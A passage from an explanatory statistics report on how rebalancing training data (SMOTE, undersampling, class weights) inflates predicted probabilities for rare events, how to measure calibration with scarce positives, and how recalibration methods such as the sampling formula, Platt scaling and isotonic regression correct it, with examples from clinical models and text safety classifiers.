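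Two of the data sets are weaker evidence than they look. For cardiovascular death, which occurred in about 3% of people, the model trained on "original" data already had an intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201. These values suggest its training already included some rebalancing, such as class weights. For weekly low blood sugar, the stated prevalence of 9.6% implies that undersampling should shift the intercept by −2.2, but it shifted by only −1.0. The Brier scores are also too high for a calibrated model at that prevalence, so events probably made up more than 9.6% of the data used for the models.

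Other studies of patient records mostly agree. According to Intharah and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2024) developed and externally validated 1,566 models on four health databases and found that random oversampling and undersampling generally did not raise the AUC and led to overestimated risks. In a PubMed search, Intharah and colleagues found 14 studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine found worse calibration after oversampling, four found no harm and one had mixed results.

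### Is SMOTE harmless in tree ensembles?

Liu is less critical of SMOTE. In random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE raised the average gap between scores and event frequencies only from 0.052 to 0.061, while the AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.867. Liu thinks the better ranking usually justifies the worse calibration and sees undersampling as the main danger.

Other results in the same experiment make the AUC gain less impressive. Class weights raised the AUC to 0.861 without any synthetic data. After Liu recalibrated the SMOTE model to make its probabilities usable, its AUC was 0.848, slightly below the original model's. Part of this loss occurred because recalibration needed 30% of the training data.

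An average gap of 0.01 or 0.02 can also be large when events are rare. In Liu's most imbalanced data set, 1.4% of cases were events, and SMOTE raised the average gap from 0.008 to 0.019, which is more than the prevalence of 0.014. If all the errors were overestimates, the scores would add up to more than twice the actual number of events.

Undersampling raised the gap on the same data to 0.395, but it left only about 50 training cases. To test whether the small sample caused the gap, Liu trained another model on a balanced random sample of the same size. Its gap was 0.397, so Liu attributes most of the damage to the lack of data. But both samples were balanced, so the test cannot separate the effect of sample size from the effect of balancing. Balancing alone would raise the score of a case with average risk from 1.4% to 50%, which is enough to explain the whole gap.

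### The case for rebalancing

Rebalancing became popular because early experiments showed better ranking. In *SMOTE*, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) combined synthetic events with undersampling and obtained better ROC curves than with undersampling alone. Their method also did better than changing the assumed prevalence in a naive Bayes classifier or the error costs in Ripper, a program that learns rules. Both alternatives resemble moving the threshold, so the result was evidence in favor of SMOTE. The experiments covered nine data sets and simple classifiers.

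*An empirical comparison and evaluation of minority oversampling techniques* (Kovács, 2019), the largest independent comparison, also favours oversampling. It tested 85 methods on 104 data sets. Intharah and colleagues report that SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree. Training without oversampling gave worse results than SMOTE for all four kinds of classifier on every measure. The best of the 85 methods beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 in AUC.

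These gains are too large to dismiss, and they have plausible causes. For example, simplifying a decision tree can remove the few branches that describe a rare class, and adding events to the training data can preserve those branches. But Kovács did not include strong tree ensembles, class weights or tuned thresholds. A gain for a support vector machine is a reason to rebalance only if the developer has to use that model, since another may rank cases as well or better without rebalancing.

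Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, compared balancing methods on three state-of-the-art classifiers and on the weaker ones used in earlier work. Balancing helped the weak classifiers but did not improve the strong ones' predictions. They also identified several other situations in which balancing works, and observed that earlier studies had shown it to be useful by focusing on such situations.

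In *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) report large gains in AUC, even for strong models. They predicted which of 7,570 urology patients would return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days; 10% did. A random forest's AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.93 with SMOTE and to 0.96 with ADASYN, a related method. A neural network's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.93 with either method. All the rebalanced models overestimated the risk, but Welvaars and colleagues argue that a poorly calibrated model can still be useful if doctors only need to separate high-risk from low-risk patients.

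That argument is sound for decisions that depend only on ranking, but the AUC gains are doubtful. After undersampling, the logistic regression had a recall of 66%, a precision of 70% and an AUC of 0.77. At a prevalence of 10%, that recall and precision imply a false-positive rate of about 3%, and a ROC curve through that point would normally have an AUC of at least 0.81. At a prevalence of 50%, they imply a false-positive rate of 28%, which fits an AUC of 0.77. So Welvaars and colleagues probably calculated these results on balanced data.

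If the test data also contained synthetic events, some of them would lie very close to events in the training data and be easy to recognise. The results fit this explanation, since undersampling, which creates no synthetic events, raised the random forest's AUC only from 0.82 to 0.83. Intharah and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on preterm birth, where more than 20 studies had near-perfect results that fell sharply once other researchers split the data before oversampling.

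A more certain advantage of undersampling is that it saves computation. *Osteoporotic hip fracture prediction from risk factors available in administrative claims data* describes a model for an event with a prevalence of about 3%. The researchers kept all the fractures and removed other cases until the ratio was 3 to 7, which left 20,456 people for training. Keeping every fracture at that ratio implies a full training set of about 200,000 people. They decided against complete balance because it would have discarded too many cases. Their ratio also causes less inflation, multiplying the odds by about 14, compared with 32 for complete balance.

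### Rebalancing against a tuned threshold

Many comparisons overstate the value of rebalancing because they leave the threshold at 0.5. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* describes models that predict which people with diabetes will need a lot of hospital care. The models had similar AUCs with and without oversampling (randomly copying events in the training data). The researchers dropped the models without oversampling as "not useful" because they classified almost every patient as a non-case. Since the AUCs were similar, a lower threshold would probably have raised these models' recall to about that of the oversampled ones.

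Intharah and colleagues measured how much the choice of metric matters. They compared SMOTE against no resampling for each of six learning algorithms on 106 data sets, a total of 636 comparisons. The G-mean in this table is the square root of the product of recall and specificity.

| Measure | Comparisons in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| AUC | 49.7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 34.3% |
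| Brier score | at most 26.1% |

SMOTE does best on measures that depend on a threshold. In the ovarian tumour data, the model trained on natural data had a G-mean of 0.55 at a threshold of 0.5, with 31% recall and 96% specificity. Either balancing the training data or lowering the threshold raised the G-mean to about 0.74. Researchers who report only the G-mean at 0.5 would attribute the whole improvement to balancing.

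Intharah and colleagues got a higher G-mean by tuning the threshold on the training data, with the class mix unchanged, than by using SMOTE. The median difference was 0.039 for one of two tree ensembles and 0.040 for the other. With these ensembles, class weights did not differ significantly from SMOTE on any of the four measures tested. A developer can therefore raise the G-mean by tuning the threshold, without distorting the scores, though the G-mean is not a good target because it ignores precision.

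Studies of new oversampling methods have rarely included these simple alternatives. Among 71 experimental studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, three compared their method with a moved threshold and one with plain class weights. None measured calibration. Of the 69 that proposed a new method, 68 reported it as the best overall. In the remaining study, the only one with a plan registered in advance, the new method did no better than class weights, copied events or no resampling.

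### Rarer events and text classifiers

The experiments that report calibration intercepts cover events that occur in at least 1% of cases, while severe problems in chatbot conversations can occur in 0.1% or fewer. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues expect the overestimate to persist for rarer events, and the close match between results and theory at event rates from 1% to 30% supports that expectation.

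Almost all of this evidence also comes from tabular data, most of it clinical, and none of the experiments above trained a neural network on text. The shift itself probably occurs in those networks too, because it follows from the training loss. The neural network for self-reported diabetes matched the theoretical shift almost exactly after undersampling, and the chest X-ray networks of Caplin and colleagues came close to it with class weights.

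It is much less clear whether rebalancing improves the ranking of a text classifier. Many text classifiers start from a language model pretrained on a large amount of other text, and none of the clinical models closely resemble them. The nearest comparison is Intharah and colleagues' test of TabPFN-3.5, a network pretrained on artificial tables. SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017 and its precision-recall area by 0.032. This is only weak evidence about language models, because they take text instead of a fixed list of measurements.

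Intharah and colleagues cite experiments in which image-recognition networks did better when they learned features from the natural class mix and used balanced data only to retrain the final classifier. They also cite evidence that these networks are more overconfident when trained on very uneven classes than on balanced ones. A text classifier trained at the natural prevalence could therefore avoid the shift from rebalancing and still have badly calibrated scores.

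## How can one tell whether probabilities are calibrated when positives are scarce?

When events are rare, two popular ways to check calibration, expected calibration error and the Brier score, can give excellent results even if the predicted probabilities are several times too high. Dividing the number of events by the sum of the predicted probabilities measures this error directly, but a precise estimate requires many labelled cases.

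Tripling the odds for every score of the three-score detector changes 0.4, 0.04 and 0.0002 to 0.67, 0.11 and 0.0006. The scores for 100,000 conversations then add up to 238 expected unsafe conversations, but only 100 are unsafe. A good measure of calibration should make that error obvious.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between scores and event frequencies. Analysts sort cases into bins by score, typically ten bins of equal width, and calculate

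ECE = Σ (over bins) of (share of cases in the bin) × |share of events in the bin − average score in the bin|

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute differences between predicted and observed rates, so it is small whenever both rates are small. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a model that gives every case a score of 0.3% overstates the risk threefold, but its ECE is only 0.002. A model that gives every case a score of zero has an even lower ECE of 0.001. The detector with tripled odds has an ECE of 0.0014.

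Equal-width bins can also hide errors completely. For the original detector, the bin from 0 to 0.1 holds 99.9% of all conversations, 60 of them unsafe. If its scores of 0.04 became 0.06 and its scores of 0.0002 became zero, the scores in that bin would still add up to 60. The ECE would be zero even though 20 unsafe conversations would have a score of zero.

Many studies of language models use another version of ECE, which compares a model's confidence in its decisions with its accuracy. Confidence is the score if the model flags a case and one minus the score if it doesn't. Suppose half of the cases have a score of 0.3 and a true probability of 0.1, and the other half have a score of 0.7 and a true probability of 0.5. Every score is 0.2 too high. But the model is 70% confident in every decision, and it is right 90% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second, or 70% overall, so this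 ECE is also zero.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the expected calibration error (ECE) of a model with fixed calibration falls as the test set grows, because chance creates gaps between predicted and observed rates in small bins even when the scores are right. So ECE values from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

Calculating ECE separately for events and non-events doesn't show whether a model is calibrated. Among events, the event frequency is always 100%, so a correct score of 0.04 looks 96 percentage points too low. The original three-score detector is perfectly calibrated, but its ECE would be 0.82 on unsafe conversations and below 0.001 on safe ones. *EVEREST* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that forecasts solar flares, with an ECE of 0.42 on 104 periods with a flare and 0.01 on 71,625 periods without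 one. The paper attributes the high ECE to the small number of flares, but even a perfectly calibrated model would have a high ECE on flare periods unless it predicted flares with near certainty.

A class-specific ECE can also make a bad model look good. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators, using confidence-based ECE. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of benign items. Its ECE was 0.730 on those items but only 0.030 on harmful ones, because a model that confidently flags almost everything is nearly always right about harmful items.

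### Brier scores

The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, has a similar weakness. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that a probability that is wrong by e raises the expected Brier score by only e². If every case has a true probability of 0.1%, predicting 0.3% therefore adds only 0.000004 to an expected score of about 0.001.

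Non-events make up 99.9% of the cases averaged in the Brier score, and each adds almost nothing if its predicted probability is low. The usual baseline, a model that predicts the prevalence p for every case, has a Brier score of p(1 − p). *MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.045 for a prototype that looks for 14 findings in chest X-rays. Always predicting each finding's prevalence would score 0.047.

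Beating that baseline doesn't show that scores are calibrated, because good ranking can offset inflated probabilities. The detector with tripled odds has a Brier score of 0.00095, slightly better than the baseline's 0.0010. Small samples make the Brier score even less informative. In one of Hoessly's simulations, perfect predictions for 300 patients gave Brier scores between 0.037 and 0.074 in 95% of runs. Adding 0.1 to every probability raised the median only from 0.054 to 0.064.

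Some researchers have tried to focus on the rare class by calculating the Brier score on events alone. For an event, the squared difference is (1 − score)², so a higher score is always better, however unlikely the event was. The three-score detector shows the effect:

| Scores | Sum of scores | ECE | Brier score, all cases | Brier score, unsafe cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.71 |
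| Odds tripled | 238 | 0.0014 | 0.0009 | 0.56 |
| After balanced training | 17,700 | 0.18 | 0.038 | 0.14 |
| 1 for every case | 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |

Evaluating probabilities only on the positives can favor badly calibrated ones. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, argued that models trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probabilities of the rarer class. In a 2014 follow-up, they concluded that undersampling improved these probabilities because it lowered the Brier score on the rarer class. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that the lower score only means that the probabilities for this class moved closer to 1.

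### Observed and expected events

The simplest good check divides the number of events observed by the number expected, which is the sum of the scores:

O/E = number of events/sum of scores

A ratio below 1 means the scores are too high on average. The ratio is 0.33 for the model that gives everyone 0.3%, 0.42 for the detector with tripled odds and 0.006 for the detector after balanced training. Only the numerator requires labels, because the denominator is the sum of the scores, which an operator can compute for all traffic.

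The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error in log-odds. It is the constant that must be added to every score's log-odds for the corrected scores to add up to the number of events. It is −1.1 for the tripled odds and −6.9 for balanced training at a prevalence of 0.1%. If all scores are small, the intercept is close to the logarithm of O/E. With higher scores the two can differ, because a score cannot exceed 1 and so rises by a smaller factor than its odds. Tripling the odds for a score of 0.4, for example, raises the score only 1.7-fold.

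The calibration slope measures spread and stays at 1 if all odds are inflated by the same factor, so scores can be badly inflated even when the slope is perfect. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) examined 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends reporting all three measures with confidence intervals, both overall and for important subgroups. It rejects the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a common alternative that groups cases by score and gives a p-value, because the grouping is arbitrary and the p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

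### Reliability diagrams on a logarithmic scale

O/E can be 1 even if some scores are too high and others too low. A reliability diagram shows where the errors are, but on ordinary axes from 0 to 1 nearly all cases in a rare-event problem sit in the bottom left corner. These are the points for the detector with tripled odds:

| Score | Observed share of events | 95% interval | Distance below the diagonal | Overestimate |
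|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 40% | 30% to 50% | 27 points | 1.7-fold |
| 11% | 4.0% | 2.9% to 5.4% | 7 points | 2.8-fold |
| 0.06% | 0.020% | 0.012% to 0.031% | 0.04 points | 3.0-fold |

On ordinary axes, the last point appears to lie on the diagonal, even though its score is three times too high and 98.9% of conversations have that score. With log-odds on both axes, all three points lie the same distance below the diagonal because each score's odds are three times too high. If the slope were below 1, the points would instead form a line flatter than the diagonal.

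If predicted probabilities are grouped into bins of equal width or with equal numbers of cases, many bins will contain no events. It works better to widen the bins where events are scarce, so that each contains at least ten or so events. If a bin still has none, its observed share of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, but the upper confidence limit can. The 95% upper limit for n cases without an event is about 3/n, so if 3,000 labelled cases include no events, the true share is probably below 0.1%.

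### How many labels does this take?

In a random sample, the standard error of the number of events is roughly the square root of that number. With 100 events, it is about 10, so a 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) extends about 20% either way. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 100 events requires labeling about 100,000 randomly chosen cases.

Common rules of thumb give similar numbers. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on repeated samples from a large data set and recommend at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice to have more than 250 events. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules only as a starting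 point, because precision also depends on how the scores are distributed.

To show the danger of small samples, they simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 events. For patients with predicted risks below 5%, the calibration curves showed observed risks from about 0 to 30%. For a new validation study, they aimed for a confidence interval with a total width of 0.22 for the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E). At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same precision would require labelling about 320,000 randomly sampled cases.

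Detecting severe inflation takes far fewer labels than measuring it precisely. After balanced training, the three-score detector's scores imply about 18 unsafe conversations in a random sample of 100. The sample will most likely contain none, which would have a chance of less than one in ten million if the scores were right. With the tripled odds, the scores imply 24 events in a random sample of 10,000, but the sample would typically contain about 10. A count that low would occur in only about one in a thousand samples if the scores were right.

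An operator can also save labels by reviewing high-scoring cases more often and correcting for it afterwards. Each labelled case gets a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. Here is an example for the original three-score detector and ten million conversations:

| Score | Conversations | Labelled | Unsafe found | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 800 | 320 | 12.5 | 4,000 |
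| 0.04 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 128 | 31.25 | 4,000 |
| 0.0002 | 9,890,000 | 23,200 | 5 | 426 | 2,131 |

The weighted total is 10,131 unsafe conversations, and the scores add up to about 10,000, so O/E is 1.01. Without the weights, the unsafe rate is 1.7% (453 of the 27,200 labelled conversations), and correct scores would look far too low. The same weights work in the regressions for the intercept and slope.

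This design is about as precise as 100,000 random labels. It doesn't save more because a fifth of all unsafe conversations have the lowest score, and finding even a few of them takes thousands of labels. Each one found represents 426 conversations, so a single labelling mistake there moves the estimate by 4%. Skipping this group would save most of the work, but the operator would know nothing about the events the detector misses.

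An operator who only needs to know whether a score of 0.04 means a 4% chance of being positive can label just the cases with that score. About 2,400 labels would be enough to estimate the share of positives among them to within 20% of its true value.

### Is a better result at a fixed threshold a sign of skill?

Many papers compare models at a threshold of 0.5, where differences in calibration can look like differences in skill. At that threshold, the three-score detector flags nothing without balanced training but catches 80 of the 100 unsafe conversations with it, although it ranks the conversations the same way in both cases.

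At a threshold of 0.5, the X-ray prototype never flagged 11 of the 14 findings in 12,000 test images, yet it ranked images better than chance for all 14. For an enlarged heart, present in 2.7% of images, it had an AUC of 0.83 but no flags. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy attribute the lack of flags to the threshold and poor calibration. But the three-score detector is perfectly calibrated and also flags nothing, so a lack of flags is not in itself evidence of poor calibration.

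*A Free Knob* (Munim, Saiem and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this problem affects published comparisons of rainfall forecasts. These forecasts predict radar intensity rather than a probability, and an event is an intensity above a fixed threshold. The usual score is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, so a model that places storms correctly but underestimates their intensity loses points for missed events.

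For each model, Munim and colleagues fitted a function that adjusts the model's predicted intensities to match those observed in separate data. The function cannot reorder pixels, so any change in the score comes from calibration in this broad sense. They tested it on two models with the same architecture, trained by different groups. At the highest intensity threshold, the second model scored 29.5% lower than the first before the adjustment and 5.3% higher after it. Before the adjustment, the models predicted only 17% and 28% as many events as occurred.

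Munim and colleagues fitted a calibration adjustment to the same map blocks that the score uses, and 64 of 450 comparisons among six forecasting systems changed sign. For CasCast, which adds a second model to sharpen an initial forecast, calibration accounted for 88% to 106% of the type of gain that had been published, depending on the method of adjustment. Poor calibration can also hide a real advantage. EarthFormer's lead over simply repeating the last radar image grew from 8% to 31% after the adjustment.

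Munim and colleagues used a probability threshold of 0.5 in one test, for a model that labels objects in photographs. Calibration changed the scores very little because the model already marked about as many pixels as it should for most kinds of object. So a fixed threshold causes trouble only if models are poorly calibrated at that threshold. Balanced training can easily cause this miscalibration in rare-event classifiers. Comparing models at the same flag rate, or giving each its own threshold chosen on separate data, avoids the problem.

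### How well calibrated are safety classifiers?

Several recent studies measure the calibration of classifiers that look for unsafe text. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared their own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, with 12 others. Most such classifiers read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them when told that the text is safe, and again when told that it is unsafe. The difference between the two results gives its score. These are average results for four of the classifiers:

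| Classifier | Area under precision-recall curve | F1 at 0.5 | ECE | Brier score | ECE on harmless prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.151 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.235 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.075 |

Qwen3Guard ranked texts best, but LLaDA-Guard had the highest F1 at a threshold of 0.5. Lek and colleagues conclude that LLaDA-Guard's advantage comes from more usable scores. The results fit this explanation, but it also means that tuning the threshold might remove Qwen3Guard's disadvantage.

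The last column covers harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. None is unsafe, so every calibration error on them is an overestimate of the risk. LLaDA-Guard overestimated it less than WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, but more than Llama Guard 3. For the other test sets, the published ECE values don't show whether the scores were too high or too low.

On a benchmark in which about half the items were harmful, Hu found an average ECE of 0.13 for four dedicated safety classifiers and 0.205 for six general-purpose language models. Hu also calculated which general-purpose model would have the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms at different prevalences. If the two errors are weighted equally, the best choice changes to OLMo-2-7B when at most 5% of content is harmful, although it misses 54% of harmful items.

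*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates, while a language model is still writing an answer, the risk that the answer will become unsafe. The model finished each partial answer 16 times, and the target probability was the share of these completions that a separate classifier judged unsafe. After ten steps of writing, ProbGuard had an ECE of 0.025 and a Brier score of 0.014 on one set of prompts answered by Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.098 and 0.115 for the best of 13 alternatives.

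This Brier score isn't comparable with those in the table, because it measures the distance to the share of continuations that are unsafe rather than to a yes-or-no outcome. If half are unsafe, a prediction of 0.5 scores 0 here but 0.25 on the usual measure. ProbGuard also had an advantage over the alternatives, because Huang and colleagues trained it to predict this share and took its training and test prompts from the same three safety datasets.

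None of these studies tests calibration at a prevalence near 0.1%. Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and they convert its scores to probabilities by assuming the two are equally common. If safe and unsafe texts in real traffic each resemble those in their data, a score that is correct under that assumption overstates the odds that a text is unsafe 999-fold at a prevalence of 0.1%. A score of 0.9 would then mean a risk of about 0.9%, and a score would have to reach 0.999 to mean a risk of 50%.

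The actual overestimate could be much smaller, because most safe conversations are probably more obviously harmless than the safe items in these test sets and may get scores close to zero. An operator can check for severe inflation by labelling random conversations until their scores add up to about four. If none of the conversations is unsafe, the scores are almost certainly too high, since correct scores would give that result less than 2% of the time.

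## How can inflated probabilities be corrected?

A correction is a function that turns each score into a better estimate of the probability. If the inflation came from rebalancing the training data and the developer knows how much the data was rebalanced, a formula can reverse it. Otherwise, someone must fit the function to cases with known outcomes, sampled at the natural prevalence. More flexible functions can correct more kinds of error, but they need more events, which are scarce.

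### Reversing the sampling with a formula

Keeping only a fraction b of the non-events in training multiplies all odds by 1/b, so multiplying them by b reverses the change. For a score s, the corrected probability is

p = bs/(1 − s + bs)

With a score of 0.5 and b = 1/99, the numerator is 0.00505 and the denominator is 0.50505, so p is 1%.

For logistic regression, King and Zeng give an equivalent correction that uses the prevalence instead of b. They subtract

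ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

from the model's constant, where τ is the prevalence in the population and ȳ is the share of events in the training data. If these are 1% and 50%, the developer subtracts ln(99), or 4.6. This version is useful when nobody recorded the sampling rate, but an error in τ affects every probability. Assuming a prevalence of 2% when it is 1% roughly doubles all the odds.

Neither version needs new labels. Piccininni and colleagues found that a correction of this kind generally gave better calibration than the rebalanced models' uncorrected scores, with the same AUC. But the formula is exact only if the model learned correct probabilities for the rebalanced data and rebalancing changed only the class mix. The developer also has to include every adjustment. If a team kept one non-event in ten and also gave events five times the weight, the odds are 50 times too high.

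SMOTE changes more than the class mix, because its synthetic events differ from real ones. When Liu applied the formula to gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE, the average expected calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and the error more than doubled on one data set. Isotonic regression, which learns the correction from labelled cases, reduced the average to 0.026.

The formula can also correct too much. Andersen and colleagues tested a gradient boosting model that predicts death within 48 hours. SMOTE led to a calibration intercept of only −0.36, compared with the theoretical value of −3.03. Applying the full correction to that model would make its predicted odds about 14 times too low.

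A developer can instead correct for undersampling during training by giving each remaining non-event a weight of 1/b. King and Zeng explain that weighting is slightly less precise than adjusting the constant, but can do better in large samples if the model has the wrong form. They prefer weighting in most cases, provided researchers also correct the standard errors. Chen, Blanchet and colleagues propose a third estimator in *Optimal Downsampling for Imbalanced Classification with Generalized Linear Models* (2024). In their experiments, it was more accurate than weighting when events were very rare, but gradually lost this advantage as events became more common.

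### Adding a fitted constant

Intercept-only recalibration estimates the shift from labelled data:

log-odds of p = c + log-odds of s

*Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* describes how to fit c with a logistic regression that fixes the coefficient of the old log-odds at 1 and estimates only the constant. The best-fitting c is called the calibration intercept. For the three-score detector with tripled odds, adding c to the old log-odds lowers the expected number of unsafe conversations from 238 to 100.

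This method can work with few events because it estimates only one number, c. When scores are small, the standard error of c is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events. With 25 events, the corrected odds could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and with 100 events by a factor of about 1.2.

Adjusting a constant is enough only if all odds are wrong by the same factor. It could not correct the overly extreme scores of the rebalanced models that Carriero and colleagues tested. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports the same limitation for a model of lung damage after radiotherapy, whose predictions were too low. Changing the constant moved the calibration intercept from 1.81 to −0.05, but the slope was still wrong. The researchers then fitted the slope as well, which gave an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Fitting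 both always produces these values on the data used for the fit, so they don't show how well calibrated the model is for new patients.

### Why temperature scaling cannot undo rebalancing

Temperature scaling adjusts only the spread of the scores, by dividing all log-odds by a number T:

log-odds of p = (log-odds of s)/T

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds by a constant T, as probably the most widely used method of recalibration. It suits neural networks that are too confident in both directions, because a T above 1 moves all other scores towards 0.5. But it can't correct the inflation caused by full class balancing. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 whatever the value of T. After full balancing, the correct probability for that score is the prevalence, which may be 1% or 0.1%.

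Temperature scaling alone can't correct the scores inflated by balanced training. At a prevalence of 1%, balanced training gives a case with a true probability of 0.1% a score of 9.0%, and one with a true probability of 10% a score of 91.7%. A temperature (T) of 0.33 would correct the first score but raise the second to 99.9%. No positive T can lower the second score to 10%, because temperature scaling can't move a score across 50%. Teams using this method therefore have to remove the shift in log-odds caused by balancing first, or fit a constant along with T.

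### Platt scaling, with and without log-odds

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the score as its only input:

log-odds of p = c + d × s

John Platt designed it in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores can be any positive or negative number. Many people have since applied it to scores between 0 and 1, including the scores of models trained on undersampled data. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that this cannot work if the model has learned the undersampled data perfectly. The proof takes the log-odds of the sampling formula:

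log-odds of p = ln(b) + log-odds of s

Platt scaling can produce only a straight line in s, but the log-odds of s are a curve that rises steeply near 0 and 1, so no choice of the line's coefficients c and d makes the two equal.

With b = 1/99, for example, a Platt line that gives the right probabilities for scores of 0.1 and 0.9 has c = −7.3 and d = 5.5. It gives a score of 0.99 a probability of 13% instead of the correct 50%, and it can never give more than 14%. The cases most likely to be events get probabilities that are much too low. Platt scaling still usually improves calibration after undersampling, because the original scores are so inflated, and that improvement can hide the problem.

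Phelps and colleagues also prove that ordinary Platt scaling can work if the model has a particular error. Let γ be the correct probability for the undersampled data, and suppose that the model's scores are related to it by

log-odds of γ = k × (s − m)

where k and m are constants. For suitable values, such as k = 10 and m = 0.5, such a model gives scores that are too close to 0.5. Adding ln(b) then gives

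log-odds of p = ln(b) − km + k × s

which is a straight line in s. Platt scaling can then correct the model's own error and the undersampling together.

For a model without this error, the solution is to replace the score with its log-odds:

log-odds of p = c + d × log-odds of s

Platt scaling on the log-odds becomes intercept-only recalibration when d = 1, temperature scaling when c = 0, and the sampling formula when c = ln(b) and d = 1. It can therefore undo rebalancing and also correct scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough, as long as the error is linear on the log-odds scale. However, Berta and colleagues note that the scikit-learn library applies Platt scaling to the probabilities themselves.

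### Beta calibration and smooth curves

Beta calibration treats the two ends of the scale separately:

log-odds of p = c + d₁ × ln(s) − d₂ × ln(1 − s)

For scores near 0, ln(1 − s) is almost zero, so d₁ determines the shape of the correction there, while d₂ determines it for scores near 1. If the two are equal, beta calibration is the same as Platt scaling on log-odds. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) traces the difference from ordinary Platt scaling to the distribution each method assumes for the scores of events and non-events. Platt scaling assumes a normal distribution for each class, and beta calibration assumes a beta distribution, which is limited to values between 0 and 1. When nearly all scores are close to zero, the data contain little information about d₂, so the correction for the highest scores can be unreliable.

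A logistic additive model replaces the straight line with a smooth curve f:

log-odds of p = f(log-odds of s)

The fitting method penalises bends, so the curve follows the general trend rather than individual cases. If the true relationship is straight, the curve becomes a straight line as the data grow. With few events, it can bend to fit chance patterns. Unless the software forces the curve to rise everywhere, it can also fall in places, giving some cases a lower probability than cases with lower scores.

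### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of an event never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher scores has a lower share of events. When no such pair is left, each case's corrected probability is the share of events in its group. The resulting step function can follow almost any increasing relationship, so it could correct the SMOTE models that the sampling formula could not.

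The steps work poorly for rare events. Any case that scores below the lowest-scoring event in the sample gets a probability of exactly zero. If the highest-scoring case is an event, cases at the top get exactly 1. Phelps and colleagues had to replace such values before computing a logarithmic score, which is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of zero.

Two variants of isotonic regression make its steps less abrupt. Centred isotonic regression plots each group's event share at the group's average score and joins the points with straight lines. Venn-Abers calibration fits the staircase twice for each new case, once treating the case as an event and once as a non-event, and combines the two resulting probabilities. If the 5,000 lowest-scoring labelled cases are all non-events and a new case scores below them, isotonic regression gives it a probability of zero, while Venn-Abers calibration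 gives about 0.02%.

Chen and colleagues construct an example in which a model trained on undersampled data gives the same score to two kinds of case with different true probabilities. Isotonic regression can then produce the correct average probability for the two kinds together, but that average is wrong for each kind.

### Results after undersampling

Phelps and colleagues compared these methods in simulations where they knew every true probability. They created data with average probabilities of about 0.2%, 2% and 11%, and chose sampling rates that roughly balanced the classes in the training data. They defined scores with known errors instead of training real models. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error, in percentage points) after recalibration on 100,000 cases. "Smooth curve" means an additive model on log-odds.

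| Scores before correction | Average probability | Formula | Platt | Platt on log-odds | Smooth curve | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for undersampled data | 0.2% | 0 | 0.045 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.082 |
| Correct for undersampled data | 2% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Correct for undersampled data | 11% | 0 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
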